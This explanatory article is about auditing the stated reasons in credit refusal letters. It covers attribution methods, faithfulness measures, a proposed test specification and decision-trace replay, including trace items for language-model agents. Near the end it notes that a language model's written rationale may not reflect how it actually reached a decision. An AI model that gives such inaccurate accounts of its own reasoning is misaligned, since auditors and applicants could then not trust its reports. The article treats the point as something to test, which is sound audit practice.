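The lender chooses how to group the inputs, and this choice affects the ranking. Several minor inputs can be combined into one major factor, or a lender can split an embarrassing factor into pieces too small to report. To check a grouped result, an auditor has to repeat the calculation with the lender's own groups, because the individual shares may not add up to the group's share. In the example, the separate shares of the three late-payment inputs add up to 4.546 log-odds, but their share as a group is 4.476. For balances, the figures are −0.173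 and −0.328.

### How the reference case decides the reason

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference profile to the lender. They describe the common practice of using values at or near the best in the data, and suggest two alternatives, medians or the nearest point at which the applicant would pass. Their demonstration used the 75th percentile of each input, which gave a reference applicant with a default risk of only 1.6 percent.

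That is a long way from the cut-off. Another applicant in the demonstration had a risk of 29.4 percent and missed the 25 percent limit by just 0.22 log-odds, but the procedure divided up a gap of 3.24 between that applicant and the reference. It mostly explained the difference between a borderline applicant and an excellent one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval, since the letter is supposed to explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved. This seems right, but many people are close to the cut-off, and choosing among them can also change the reason.

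Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, tested this with Burakov in a simulation. They generated artificial credit records in five runs and trained a model made of many small decision trees. The simulated lender refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. In each run, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had passed by no more than 0.3 log-odds. They chose these 50 either at random or by selecting those the model's trees most often placed in the same end groups as the refused applicant.

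One refused applicant had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 revolving credit limit. Revolving credit, such as a credit card, lets people borrow repeatedly up to a limit.

| | 50 random near-passing applicants | 50 most similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revolving limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Proportion with any account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
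| Contribution of late payment | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of the age of the credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Both columns use the same applicant and model. When the applicant is compared with the random group, late payment is the leading factor and revolving credit would not appear in the letter, because the applicant used no more of the credit limit than that group did. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so the difference in late payment is smaller and revolving credit is the leading factor.

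The second-largest contribution against the random group is also odd, because the age of the file counted against the applicant even though their oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulated population so that a younger file meant lower risk for people using much of their credit limit. A letter giving "limited credit experience" as the reason would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

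Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the case showed the largest shift of its kind. Across all refused applicants, though, switching from the random group to the similar group changed the leading factor for 32 percent. It moved from late payment to revolving credit for 11 percent and the other way for 5 percent. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed the leading factor for only about 7 percent. These rates come from simulated data and may differ at a real lender, but they suggest that auditors should examine the reference group at least as closely as the model.

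Almost a third of the applicants had a different main reason with the similar groups than with the random ones, but a lender's summary statistics would mostly not show this. Late payment was the leading factor in 57 percent of refusals with the random groups and 51 percent with the similar ones, while revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent.

The CFPB's comparison with barely passing applicants is closer to the random group than to the similar group. A lender that preferred the similar group would probably have to rely on the CFPB's allowance for other methods with "substantially similar" results. It would be difficult to argue that the results were substantially similar if a third of the lender's leading reasons changed.

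Retraining the model can also change the ranking. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, but only some inputs kept a consistent rank, and an input's consistency depended on its importance. Lin and Wang ranked inputs by their total effect across all accounts, so the study doesn't show how often an individual's reasons would change. Even so, the changes in rank are another reason not to skip the replay step.

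### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complex model near one applicant with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The program works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record, for instance 5,000.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the score.
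3. Give each copy a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the real record and $\sigma$ is a setting called the kernel width. At a width of 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.
4. Select a fixed number of factors and fit a linear formula to the scores, so that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible.

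The explanation consists of that formula's coefficients, which describe how the score changes around this applicant. The calculation does not use any approved applicants. Nair and colleagues object that LIME will not explain a refusal if the refused and approved applicants are far apart and a straight line fits poorly between them.

Suppose a model's penalty for missed payments stops growing after the third, and the applicant has missed six. Copies of the application with five or seven missed payments get the same penalty, so a narrow kernel gives missed payments a coefficient of about zero. LIME would then omit what may be the main reason for the refusal. A kernel wide enough to include copies with no missed payments would restore it to the explanation.

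The operator therefore influences the reasons by choosing the kernel width, and no width solves every problem. Experiments in *OptiLIME* (2020) show that with a wider kernel, the coefficients are more stable from run to run but the formula fits the model less closely. Because the copies are random, two runs with the same settings can produce different reasons for the same applicant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

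Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. An auditor should ask for that figure for each letter, along with the random seed, the kernel width and the number of factors.

### Counterfactual statements

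"With an income of $92,000 you would have been approved" is a counterfactual statement. To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would lead to approval. The statement describes one way to cross the cut-off, and an auditor can check it with a replacement test.

A true counterfactual can still be a misleading reason. The refused applicant in the bank example needs to lower their log-odds by 1.55. Suppose the bank's model also included income, and each additional $1,000 lowered the log-odds by 0.05. Another $32,000 would be enough for approval, so the statement above would be true for someone earning $60,000. But $60,000 may be an ordinary income among the bank's successful applicants. A letter giving only that statement would omit the card balances and the missed payment, and the applicant would reasonably conclude that they were refused for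 earning too little.

The operator decides what counts as the "smallest" change, because the program needs a way to compare $1,000 of income with one missed payment. If the comparison treats income changes as small, many letters will cite income. The operator also decides which factors may change. Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the search to factors the applicant can improve. This makes the advice more practical, but a factor such as the age of the credit file can then never appear, even when it was the main reason for the decision.

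A reference point on the cut-off line is uncertain because the lender estimated the line from data. An applicant who makes exactly the suggested change may therefore be refused by the next version of the model. Each applicant also gets a different reference point, which the lender may find hard to explain to customers who compare their letters.

### From factors to stock phrases

Once a method has selected the factors, a lookup table usually assigns a prepared phrase to each one.

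Grouping related factors makes the reasons harder to word. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a large contribution from revolving credit does not show whether the balance or percentage used was too high or the limit too low. A lender that always prints "balances too high" will sometimes give the wrong reason. Further replacement tests within the group can help, as long as the changed limit, balance and percentage remain consistent.

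The CFPB warns lenders, both in the instructions to its sample forms and in its withdrawn 2023 circular, against ticking the closest phrase when it is inaccurate. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate. If the form has no suitable phrase, the lender must add one or explain the reason under "Other".

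This offers another innocent explanation for the inquiries letter. The CFPB's main sample checklist has an item for recent inquiries but none for card balances close to the limit. A program that could print only the items on that list could not have reported the applicant's largest problem. The auditor should ask for the lookup table and check whether every factor in the model has its own phrase.

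## Turning a stated reason into a claim that can be tested

Suppose a lender has chosen a sensible reference case and has an accurate phrase for every factor. It writes to an applicant, "The main reason was your credit history." An auditor with full access to the model still cannot tell whether this is true, because the sentence could mean several things and each needs its own test.

### What the sentence could mean

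There are at least four reasonable readings:

- The decision depended on the credit history. To test this, the auditor replaces it with the reference case's credit history and checks how far the score falls.
- The credit history was enough for a refusal. The auditor keeps it, gives every other factor its reference value, and checks whether the model still refuses.
- The credit history has the largest share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. The auditor recalculates the shares.
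- A better credit history would have reversed the outcome. The auditor changes only the credit history and checks whether the model approves.

If the letter gives several reasons, the claim about reversing the outcome is ambiguous too. Changing any one of them might be enough, or the applicant might have to change them all.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* connects two of these readings to different purposes. Principal reasons identify the factors that counted most against a person, even those the person could never change. Counterfactual statements show how to get a different decision, so they tend to pick factors on which the person fell just short. According to the paper, there is no natural way to choose between the two, and people rarely recognise that they are making a choice.

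Many applicants probably read the reasons in a refusal letter as advice on how to get approved, but the reasons would often fail if tested as advice. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) calculated, for each factor, the proportion of feasible changes to that factor alone that would lead to approval. They trained a logistic regression on a public FICO dataset of 5,842 people and used SHAP to pick up to four reasons for each refusal. In 77.3 percent of cases, no feasible change to any single one of the listed factors would have led to approval. In a dataset of 120,268 people, the figure was 46.8 percent.

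SHAP was only partly responsible, because 22.2 percent of refused applicants in the FICO data had no feasible route to approval and another 36.8 percent had to change at least two factors. A lender could not truthfully have told these 59 percent that one change would be enough. Many of the letters may still have correctly identified the factors with the largest shares, so an auditor who used the reversal test would fail some lenders because of their applicants' circumstances.

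The wording of the question also affects what a reviewer notices. Arunkumar had language models rate explanations of refusals under fixed rules. When asked whether the reasons were correct, GPT-6 Luna gave 84 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings did a poor job of identifying the explanations that could lead to approval, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, the same model scored 0.97. The choice of judge also matters, since a weaker model scored only 0.67 on that question.

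### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Researchers have turned several of these readings into formulas. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two for text classifiers that highlight the words behind a prediction. One measures how the prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed, and the other how it changes when only those words remain. A credit model usually needs a value for every input, so an auditor substitutes the reference case's values instead of deleting inputs.

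Let $x$ be the applicant's record and $s(x)$ the model's score, with higher scores favouring refusal. $R$ is the set of factors named in the letter. The record $x^{\setminus R}$ has reference values for the named factors, while $x^{R}$ keeps the applicant's values for those factors and has reference values for all the others. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

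High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score falls a long way without the named factors. Low sufficiency is also good because it means the named factors alone nearly reproduce the original score. DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class as the score, but log-odds work too.

The word "sufficient" can cause confusion because it has almost opposite uses. It can describe factors that are enough for a refusal, but in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a sufficient reason is a change that is enough to produce a different decision.

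Infidelity applies to methods that give each factor a number, as SHAP and LIME do. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers and $I$ is a change to the record, drawn at random from a set the tester specifies. The predicted fall in the score after this change is $\phi^{\top}I$, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

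### One letter under several readings

The earlier four-factor example by Shanklin and colleagues shows how much these readings can differ. In it, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The original example has no cut-off, so suppose that the reference case scores −6 and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0. Both figures are invented. A cut-off of 0 corresponds to a 50 percent risk, which is much higher than a real bank would accept, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

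The applicant has all four problems and scores −6 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 3.5, which is 9.5 above the reference case. The baseline Shapley shares are 3 for late payments, 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for credit history and card use, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

| What the letter might mean | Test | Result | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| These factors have the largest shares | Compare the shares | 3 and 2.5, against 2 and 2 | Yes |
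| Fixing both would bring approval | Replace both | −2.0, approved | Yes |
| Fixing late payments would be enough | Replace late payments | 0.5, refused | No |
| Fixing inquiries would be enough | Replace inquiries | 1.0, refused | No |
| These two factors were enough for a refusal | Keep only these two | −0.5, approved | No |
| No other factor decided the outcome by itself | Replace card use | −0.5, approved | No |

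Replacing card use gets the applicant approved, because the short credit history adds nothing without it. Replacing the credit history also gets the applicant approved. The letter mentions neither card use nor credit history.

Adding a third reason would not make the letter sufficient. Credit history and card use tie for the next-largest share, and adding either one to the two named factors still gives −0.5. To produce a refusal, a set of factors must contain both credit history and card use, plus at least one of the two named factors. A list ordered by baseline Shapley share would therefore need all four factors to explain the refusal.

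Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rank the letters differently here. The letter about late payments and inquiries has a comprehensiveness of 5.5 and a sufficiency of 4. A letter about late payments and card use would have a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 6.5. This second letter is better on comprehensiveness because replacing its two factors lowers the score further, but worse on sufficiency because those factors alone produce a score of only −3.

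Infidelity depends heavily on which changes the tester chooses. If the only change replaces all four factors at once, any numbers that add up to 9.5 have an infidelity of zero, a perfect result, even if the entire 9.5 is attributed to inquiries. If the tester replaces one factor at a time, the best numbers are 4 for credit history, 4 for card use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. These add up to 13.5, and the Shapley shares have an infidelity of 2 on this test.

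Yeh and colleagues prove that many well-known explanation methods achieve the best possible infidelity score for some choice of changes to the inputs. Shapley values, for example, score best under one way of weighting groups of factors. A vendor could therefore validate a Shapley tool with a version of infidelity on which no other method can score better, and the result would not show whether the largest shares are the right thing to report. An auditor who receives a validation report should first ask which changes the vendor tested.

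A poor infidelity result can also come from the model itself. In the example, replacing either credit history or card use lowers the score by 4, and so does replacing both. No additive explanation, which gives each factor one number and sums them, can predict all three results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) suggests reporting the best fit any additive explanation could achieve alongside the score of the explanation under test. That would help an auditor decide whether the poor result comes from the reason generator or from the limits of using one number per factor.

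### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 for the case being explained. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation assigns a number to every input, and the two inputs with the highest numbers count as the stated reasons.

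| Numbers for inputs 1 to 4 | Stated reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing each input, but its two stated reasons alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20. The measures disagree even though the model is an ordinary one in which adding an input never lowers the score.

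The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with the others. Those two measures also did not reliably distinguish explanation methods, so some disagreement in practice probably comes from noisy measurement. But better measurement would not remove the disagreement in the table, because every figure there is exact.

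Shanklin and colleagues trace the exact kind of disagreement to three choices the tester makes: which altered records to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to aggregate the results into a single number. The researchers rewrite eight published measures in this form. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses one altered record and assesses how far the model's score falls, so there is nothing to aggregate. Infidelity uses many altered records, assesses the squared error of each prediction, and takes the average.

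Choosing comparisons includes choosing replacement values, which can matter a great deal in a complex model. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 percent of their available credit whom the model would approve at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. If one auditor replaced the applicant's card use with 66 percent and another with 55 percent, they would reach opposite conclusions.

How a test combines its results can be just as important. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a factor is by changing it in many ways and counting how often the outcome changes. A factor that matters at only a few values would get a low score, even though changing it to one of those values can reverse the decision.

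Because "faithfulness" does not specify what an explanation claims, Shanklin and colleagues argue that an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by how people will use the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible for researchers comparing methods, but in an audit of individual letters it would let a lender cite whichever measure its letters passed. The auditor should therefore base the result on one claim and report the others separately.

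### What the refusal-letter case settles

Shanklin and colleagues tested this approach on the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest baseline Shapley shares. They considered only refusals made by a model and its cut-off, without human review. Three arguments support a reference case close to the standard for approval. First, a letter should explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving them. Second, one of the CFPB's two selection methods uses people who barely passed. Third, Congress wanted refusal letters to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an excellent applicant is less useful for that.

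The invented reference score of −6 in the four-factor example would not meet this standard, because it is far below the cut-off of 0.

The case study leaves open how to treat factors that act together. Shapley values are a good way to divide up a score because they share out a joint effect without counting it twice. They support naming the factors with the largest shares only if "principal reason" means the largest share of responsibility for the gap, and the rules do not define it that way. The letter's educational purpose is a reason against naming factors this way, because the applicant in the example would benefit more from checking the card use figure. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this conflict and leave the choices of assessment and aggregation to later work.

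They also show that choosing the largest Shapley shares is mathematically the same as maximising one faithfulness measure. That measure tests whether replacing a group of factors lowers the score more when the group contains more of the factors named in the letter. If a bank used it to check letters from the Wells Fargo procedure, every letter would get the best possible result for its length, so the check could not reveal a wrong choice of claim.

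### When either of two factors is enough

Replacing one factor at a time has an advantage over sharing out the gap because it catches the card use problem. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that it fails when either of two factors alone triggers the same penalty.

Suppose a model adds 4 to the log-odds if an applicant has a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and adds nothing more for having both. The reference case scores −2, and the bank refuses anyone above 0. An applicant with both problems scores 2. Replacing either one with its reference value leaves the score at 2, because the other still adds 4. An auditor who tested one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although replacing both lowers the score to −2 and the applicant is approved.

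A letter that names only the bankruptcy has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible value, because replacing the bankruptcy doesn't change the score. Its sufficiency is also 0, but that is the best possible value, because keeping only the bankruptcy reproduces the whole score.

Baseline Shapley gives the two factors 2 log-odds each, the same as it gave credit history and card use. Yet replacing one factor's value removes all 4 log-odds in one case and none in the other. An auditor therefore cannot predict the effect of a replacement from the shares and has to run the replacements, including some that change several factors together.

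Overlapping inputs can cause the same problem. Sudjianto and Burakov describe two fields that record the same missed payment. Removing either one leaves the information in the other, so each seems to add no information about the risk of default. The auditor can solve this by treating both fields as one factor. That would not work for the bankruptcy and the court judgment, because an applicant would recognise them as separate reasons.

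A measure called responsibility handles both kinds of interaction. As defined in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026), it is

$$\text{responsibility}=\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $n$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this factor reverses the decision. A factor that can never make the difference has a responsibility of 0. The bankruptcy and the judgment each get 1/2, because each matters once the other is gone. In the four-factor example, credit history and card use get 1, while late payments and inquiries get 1/2.

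Responsibility depends on the number of changes, regardless of their size. If an applicant missed the cut-off by 0.01 log-odds, an inquiries factor worth 0.02 would have a responsibility of 1, the highest possible. An auditor who uses responsibility therefore also needs to set a minimum effect on the score.

### A specification to adopt before testing

The following specification uses responsibility as its main test. The auditor should date it before seeing any results. The numerical limits are suggestions that the auditor can change before testing begins.

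1. Decisions: include refusals made by the scoring model and its cut-off alone, provided that replay reproduces the recorded score.
2. Factors: list every factor and the inputs it contains. Replace linked inputs together, and treat duplicate records of the same event as one factor.
3. Reference cases: compare each refused applicant with 50 randomly chosen applicants who passed by no more than 0.3 log-odds. Use their actual values as replacements.
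4. Claim: each named factor contributed to the refusal, and no unnamed factor contributed as much as any of those named.
5. Test: for each factor, find the smallest set of other replacements that leaves the refusal in place but turns it into an approval once this factor is replaced too. Allow up to three other replacements. The final replacement must lower the log-odds by at least 0.10.
6. Verdict on each factor: record a false inclusion if a named factor has no such set. Record an omission if an unnamed factor needs no more other replacements than a named factor that passed. If all the named factors fail, every unnamed factor that passes is an omission. Record a reason as untestable if it does not correspond to any listed factor.
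7. Verdict on the letter: take the verdict that holds for more than half of the reference cases, and mark the others as disputed. One false inclusion or omission is enough to fail the letter. Do not let a correct reason cancel out a false one.
8. Other results: report the largest shares, sufficiency, and whether fixing the named factors would bring approval. Do not use them to change the verdict.

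With the single reference case from the four-factor example, the letter citing late payments and inquiries fails. Neither reason is a false inclusion, since replacing either factor can change the decision once the other has been replaced. But the letter omits credit history and card use, either of which changes the decision when replaced alone. A letter naming only those two factors would pass, even though late payments have the largest share. An auditor who thinks the factor with the largest share must always appear should add that requirement to the claim before testing. For this applicant, the letter would then need to give all four reasons.

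## What a decision trace must contain

The specification in the previous section covers only refusals that an auditor can replay. Replay depends on what the lender stored when it made the decision, often months before anyone questions the reason. If the lender kept only the application, the score and a copy of the letter, it can prove what reason it gave the applicant, but an auditor can't check whether that reason was true.

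### A specimen record

The table shows a full trace for the applicant whose letter gave "too many recent inquiries" as the only reason. The entries are invented, and all times are on 14 May 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Item | Entry for this refusal | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Credit file received 10:02:11: card balance $9,400, limit $10,000, one missed payment, five inquiries | Check that the model worked from the applicant's real data |
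| Transformed inputs | Card use 94%, category "90% or more"; one missed payment; inquiries "5 or more" | Tell a data-processing error from a model error |
| Policy rules before and after the score | Recent bankruptcy: checked, none found. Identity: confirmed. No rules after the score | Establish which stage refused the applicant |
| Model version | Scorecard 4.2, with a fingerprint of the file | Run replacement tests on the right model |
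| Score | −1.39 | Confirm that replay worked |
| Cut-off | Refuse above −2.94, in force since 1 March | Tell whether a different score would have changed the outcome |
| Human steps | None | Rule out a reviewer's decision |
| Reason generator | Version 2.1, using averages for barely passing applicants from 3 January | Reproduce the ranking of the factors |
| Generator's output | Card balances 0.90, missed payment 0.65, inquiries 0.01 | Tell a wrong ranking from a wrong letter |
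| Text sent | "Too many recent inquiries", copied from the last of the bureau's key factors | Test the stated reason at all |
| Timestamps | Rules 10:02:12, score 10:02:13, reasons 10:02:14, letter 03:00 on 15 May | Put the stages in order |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. If someone changes the model but keeps the name "Scorecard 4.2", its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the trace.

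In this case the auditor can find the fault without testing the model. The reason generator ranked card balances first and the missed payment second, but the program that printed the letter used the last entry from the credit bureau's list instead of that ranking. If the trace had held only the letter and the score, the auditor would have known the reason was wrong but not which program to fix.

A decision trace must contain both the raw inputs and the transformed inputs calculated from them. Without the transformed inputs, an auditor can replay the decision only if somebody kept the old transformation code. The auditor also needs the raw inputs to tell whether "94%" came from a correct credit limit or a mistyped one.

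A trace with an entry in every row can still be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested automatic checks on a format for decision records. The basic check, which compares a record with the required list of fields, accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. A false record passed every check because the checks looked only at the record itself. An auditor therefore has to compare the trace with something outside it, such as the credit bureau's own copy of the file or the applicant's copy of the letter.

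### When a rule refused the applicant before the score

Sometimes the order of events is enough to prove a reason false. Suppose the same bank automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, and another applicant's trace looks like this:

- 09:15:02: application complete
- 09:15:03: bankruptcy rule met, application refused, remaining rules not run
- 02:00:00 the next day: overnight program scores all of the day's applications to monitor the model; score −1.72
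- 02:00:04: reason generator selects card balances and a missed payment
- 03:00:00: letter sent, giving those two reasons

The bank refused the applicant almost 17 hours before it calculated the score, so the two reasons in this letter had no part in the decision. The letter omits the bankruptcy, which is the one reason the bank had to disclose. An auditor who looked only at the scoring model would still pass the letter, because replay gives −1.72, which is above the cut-off, and both factors pass the replacement test.

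The entry "not run" also matters. If the program recorded the unchecked rules as passed, the auditor might conclude, without evidence, that the applicant would have been approved if not for the bankruptcy.

An applicant may pass the score cut-off and then fail a rule that runs afterwards, such as a limit on total debt. The trace therefore has to record both results and identify which one ended the application.

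Some stages of a decision may happen at another company. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the whole decision pipeline, meaning the chain of data and processing that leads to a decision and the effects that follow. They point out that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. For example, a bank may refuse an applicant because a fraud-detection company flagged them as "high risk". The bank's trace can prove that the flag decided the outcome, but only the other company's records can show what the flag was based on. The bank should at least store the flag, the time it arrived and the version of the service that produced it, and its contract should give auditors access to the other company's records.

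### Replay, step by step

For a scoring model, the auditor can replay the decision one stage at a time and stop at the first mismatch:

1. Load the raw inputs from the trace. Do not request a new credit file.
2. Run the recorded version of the transformation code and compare the result with the stored transformed inputs.
3. Run the policy rules in their recorded order and check that the same ones are met.
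4. Check the model's fingerprint, run the model, and compare the scores. Set a tolerance beforehand, such as 0.001 log-odds, because different computers can round differently.
5. Apply the recorded cut-off and any later rules, and compare the outcome.
6. Run the reason generator with its stored reference data and random seed, and compare the ranking.
7. Produce the letter and compare it with the text sent.

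A mismatch at step 2 often means that the inputs have changed since the decision. Many companies overwrite each input when new data arrives. If the refused applicant has since paid down the cards, a replay from the current database might set card use at 30 percent instead of 94 percent. It would then show whether the bank would refuse the applicant today, rather than reproduce the original decision.

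Missing values can cause a mismatch even when nobody has changed the applicant's file. Suppose the bank's model also uses income, at the earlier rate of 0.05 log-odds per $1,000, and an applicant leaves that box empty. The bank's program fills in the median income of recent applicants, which is $61,000 in May. The score is −2.85, just above the cut-off, and the bank refuses. By November the median is $64,000, so the same application scores −3.00 and passes. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists filling in missing values among the human choices in model building that can affect a model's output. The trace should mark the $61,000 as filled in. Otherwise a letter might give "insufficient income" as a reason to someone whose income the bank never knew.

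At step 4, the usual cause is a silent change to the model, such as when staff recalibrate it without giving it a new version number. The fingerprint detects this if the lender controls the model, but not if the model runs on a vendor's computers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that vendors update these models without notice, so the version a bank validated may no longer be the one running.

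Randomness mostly enters at step 6. A scorecard gives the same score every time, but LIME and many versions of SHAP can vary between runs, so the trace needs to include the random seed. If the lender didn't store it, the auditor can run the generator many times and report how often it produces the stated reasons, but may not be able to recover the original ranking.

### Further items for language models and agents

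When a language model makes or recommends the decision, its inputs include everything in the prompt. An agent, meaning a model that can look things up and take actions through other programs, also gathers inputs during the run. The trace therefore needs more items:

- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the applicant and the loan officer never see
- the text of every retrieved document, since a web link may lead to different text later
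- each tool call, with the request, the result and any error
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness the model uses in choosing words
- the provider's exact model version, and the lender's own version if it trained the model further
- the model's raw output, the decision that the program extracted from it, and any earlier attempts

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which uses records of 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors, shows that these items can be recorded wrongly. For one provider, the logs listed a temperature of zero, the setting for the least randomness, but the program had never sent that setting, so the runs used the provider's default. An auditor who trusted the logs would have replayed those runs at the wrong temperature.

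The program also had to find a permitted decision in each model's answer. When it could not find one, it recorded a default, "investigate" for the compliance alerts and "quarantine" for the data errors, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. In a lending system, a program with this fault could refuse an applicant because it misread the model's answer, and a reason generator might then explain a decision the model never made.

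A model may reach the same decision through different tool calls each time it runs. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84 percent of the 50 data-error cases, but made the same sequence of tool calls on only 26 percent. In one case, it quarantined a negative trade price every time but called the tool for alerting a human in only one run. Some differences are harmless, such as making the same two lookups in a different order, but others change which information the model had. The models in this study are more than a year old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. The logging faults came from the surrounding program and could happen with any model.

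One matching replay is weak evidence when a system's decision can vary between runs. If the model refuses an applicant 90 percent of the time and approves them otherwise, three runs will all agree 73 percent of the time, and eight runs 43 percent of the time. An auditor should report the number of runs along with the result.

The stored files also have to be linked. *Reliable Before Profitable*, a 2026 study of trading-strategy agents, gave a language model 44 run records and asked it to find specified evidence and replay the decisions. The model replayed all 44 when the files were arranged by stage and linked, but none when the same files were unarranged. An easy first step for a lender would be to label all the files from each decision with the same number.

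### Why the log does not show which inputs mattered

A complete trace shows that the model received the card balances, the missed payment and the inquiries, but not how much each one affected the decision. On a scorecard, the auditor can read this from the points. For a complex model or an agent, the auditor needs a replacement test. If an agent opened a news article about the applicant's employer before recommending refusal, the log shows that it retrieved the article. To find out whether the article affected the recommendation, the auditor has to run the case again without it.

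Many language models also write out their reasoning. The auditor has to test this text against the model's behaviour, like any other stated reason, because it may not reflect how the model reached the decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* sorts the items in an agent's record by source. The orders and tool results come from systems that the agent cannot alter, while the rationale is the only field that relies on the agent's own account. The rationale is still useful evidence because it suggests which factors to test first.

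### The reviewer's note

A loan officer's note, "refused because of unstable employment", has the same status. Cobbe and colleagues argue that records must show how people actually work with a system, because everyday practice often differs from the official procedure. But an officer can write a note in good faith and still be wrong about why they made the decision.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all the shoppers denied that it could have affected them.

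Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory about what would influence someone, instead of by observing their own thinking. A study that Nisbett published with Nancy Bellows the same year supports this, using a task closer to a hiring decision. They asked 128 students to judge a woman applying for a counselling job, and varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced them matched the guesses of outsiders who had never read the file, but not the measured effects, except for judgements of her intelligence.

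Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 and asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about 26 percent when the researchers counted suspicions reported later. The explanations for swapped faces were about as specific and confident as those for faces participants had chosen. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

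These experiments show that an auditor cannot rely on a reviewer's sincerity or confidence to judge whether a note is accurate. Most reviewers' notes could still be accurate. Choosing between faces or between stockings takes seconds and has no agreed criteria, whereas a loan officer working through a checklist may well give a more accurate account.

The trace should therefore include facts about the review that do not depend on the reviewer's memory, such as which documents they opened, whether they saw the model's recommendation before deciding, when they decided, when they wrote the note and whether anyone edited it later. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss how people carried out their oversight. If a reviewer opened no documents and confirmed the refusal after four seconds, a note about unstable employment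 probably describes the model's recommendation.

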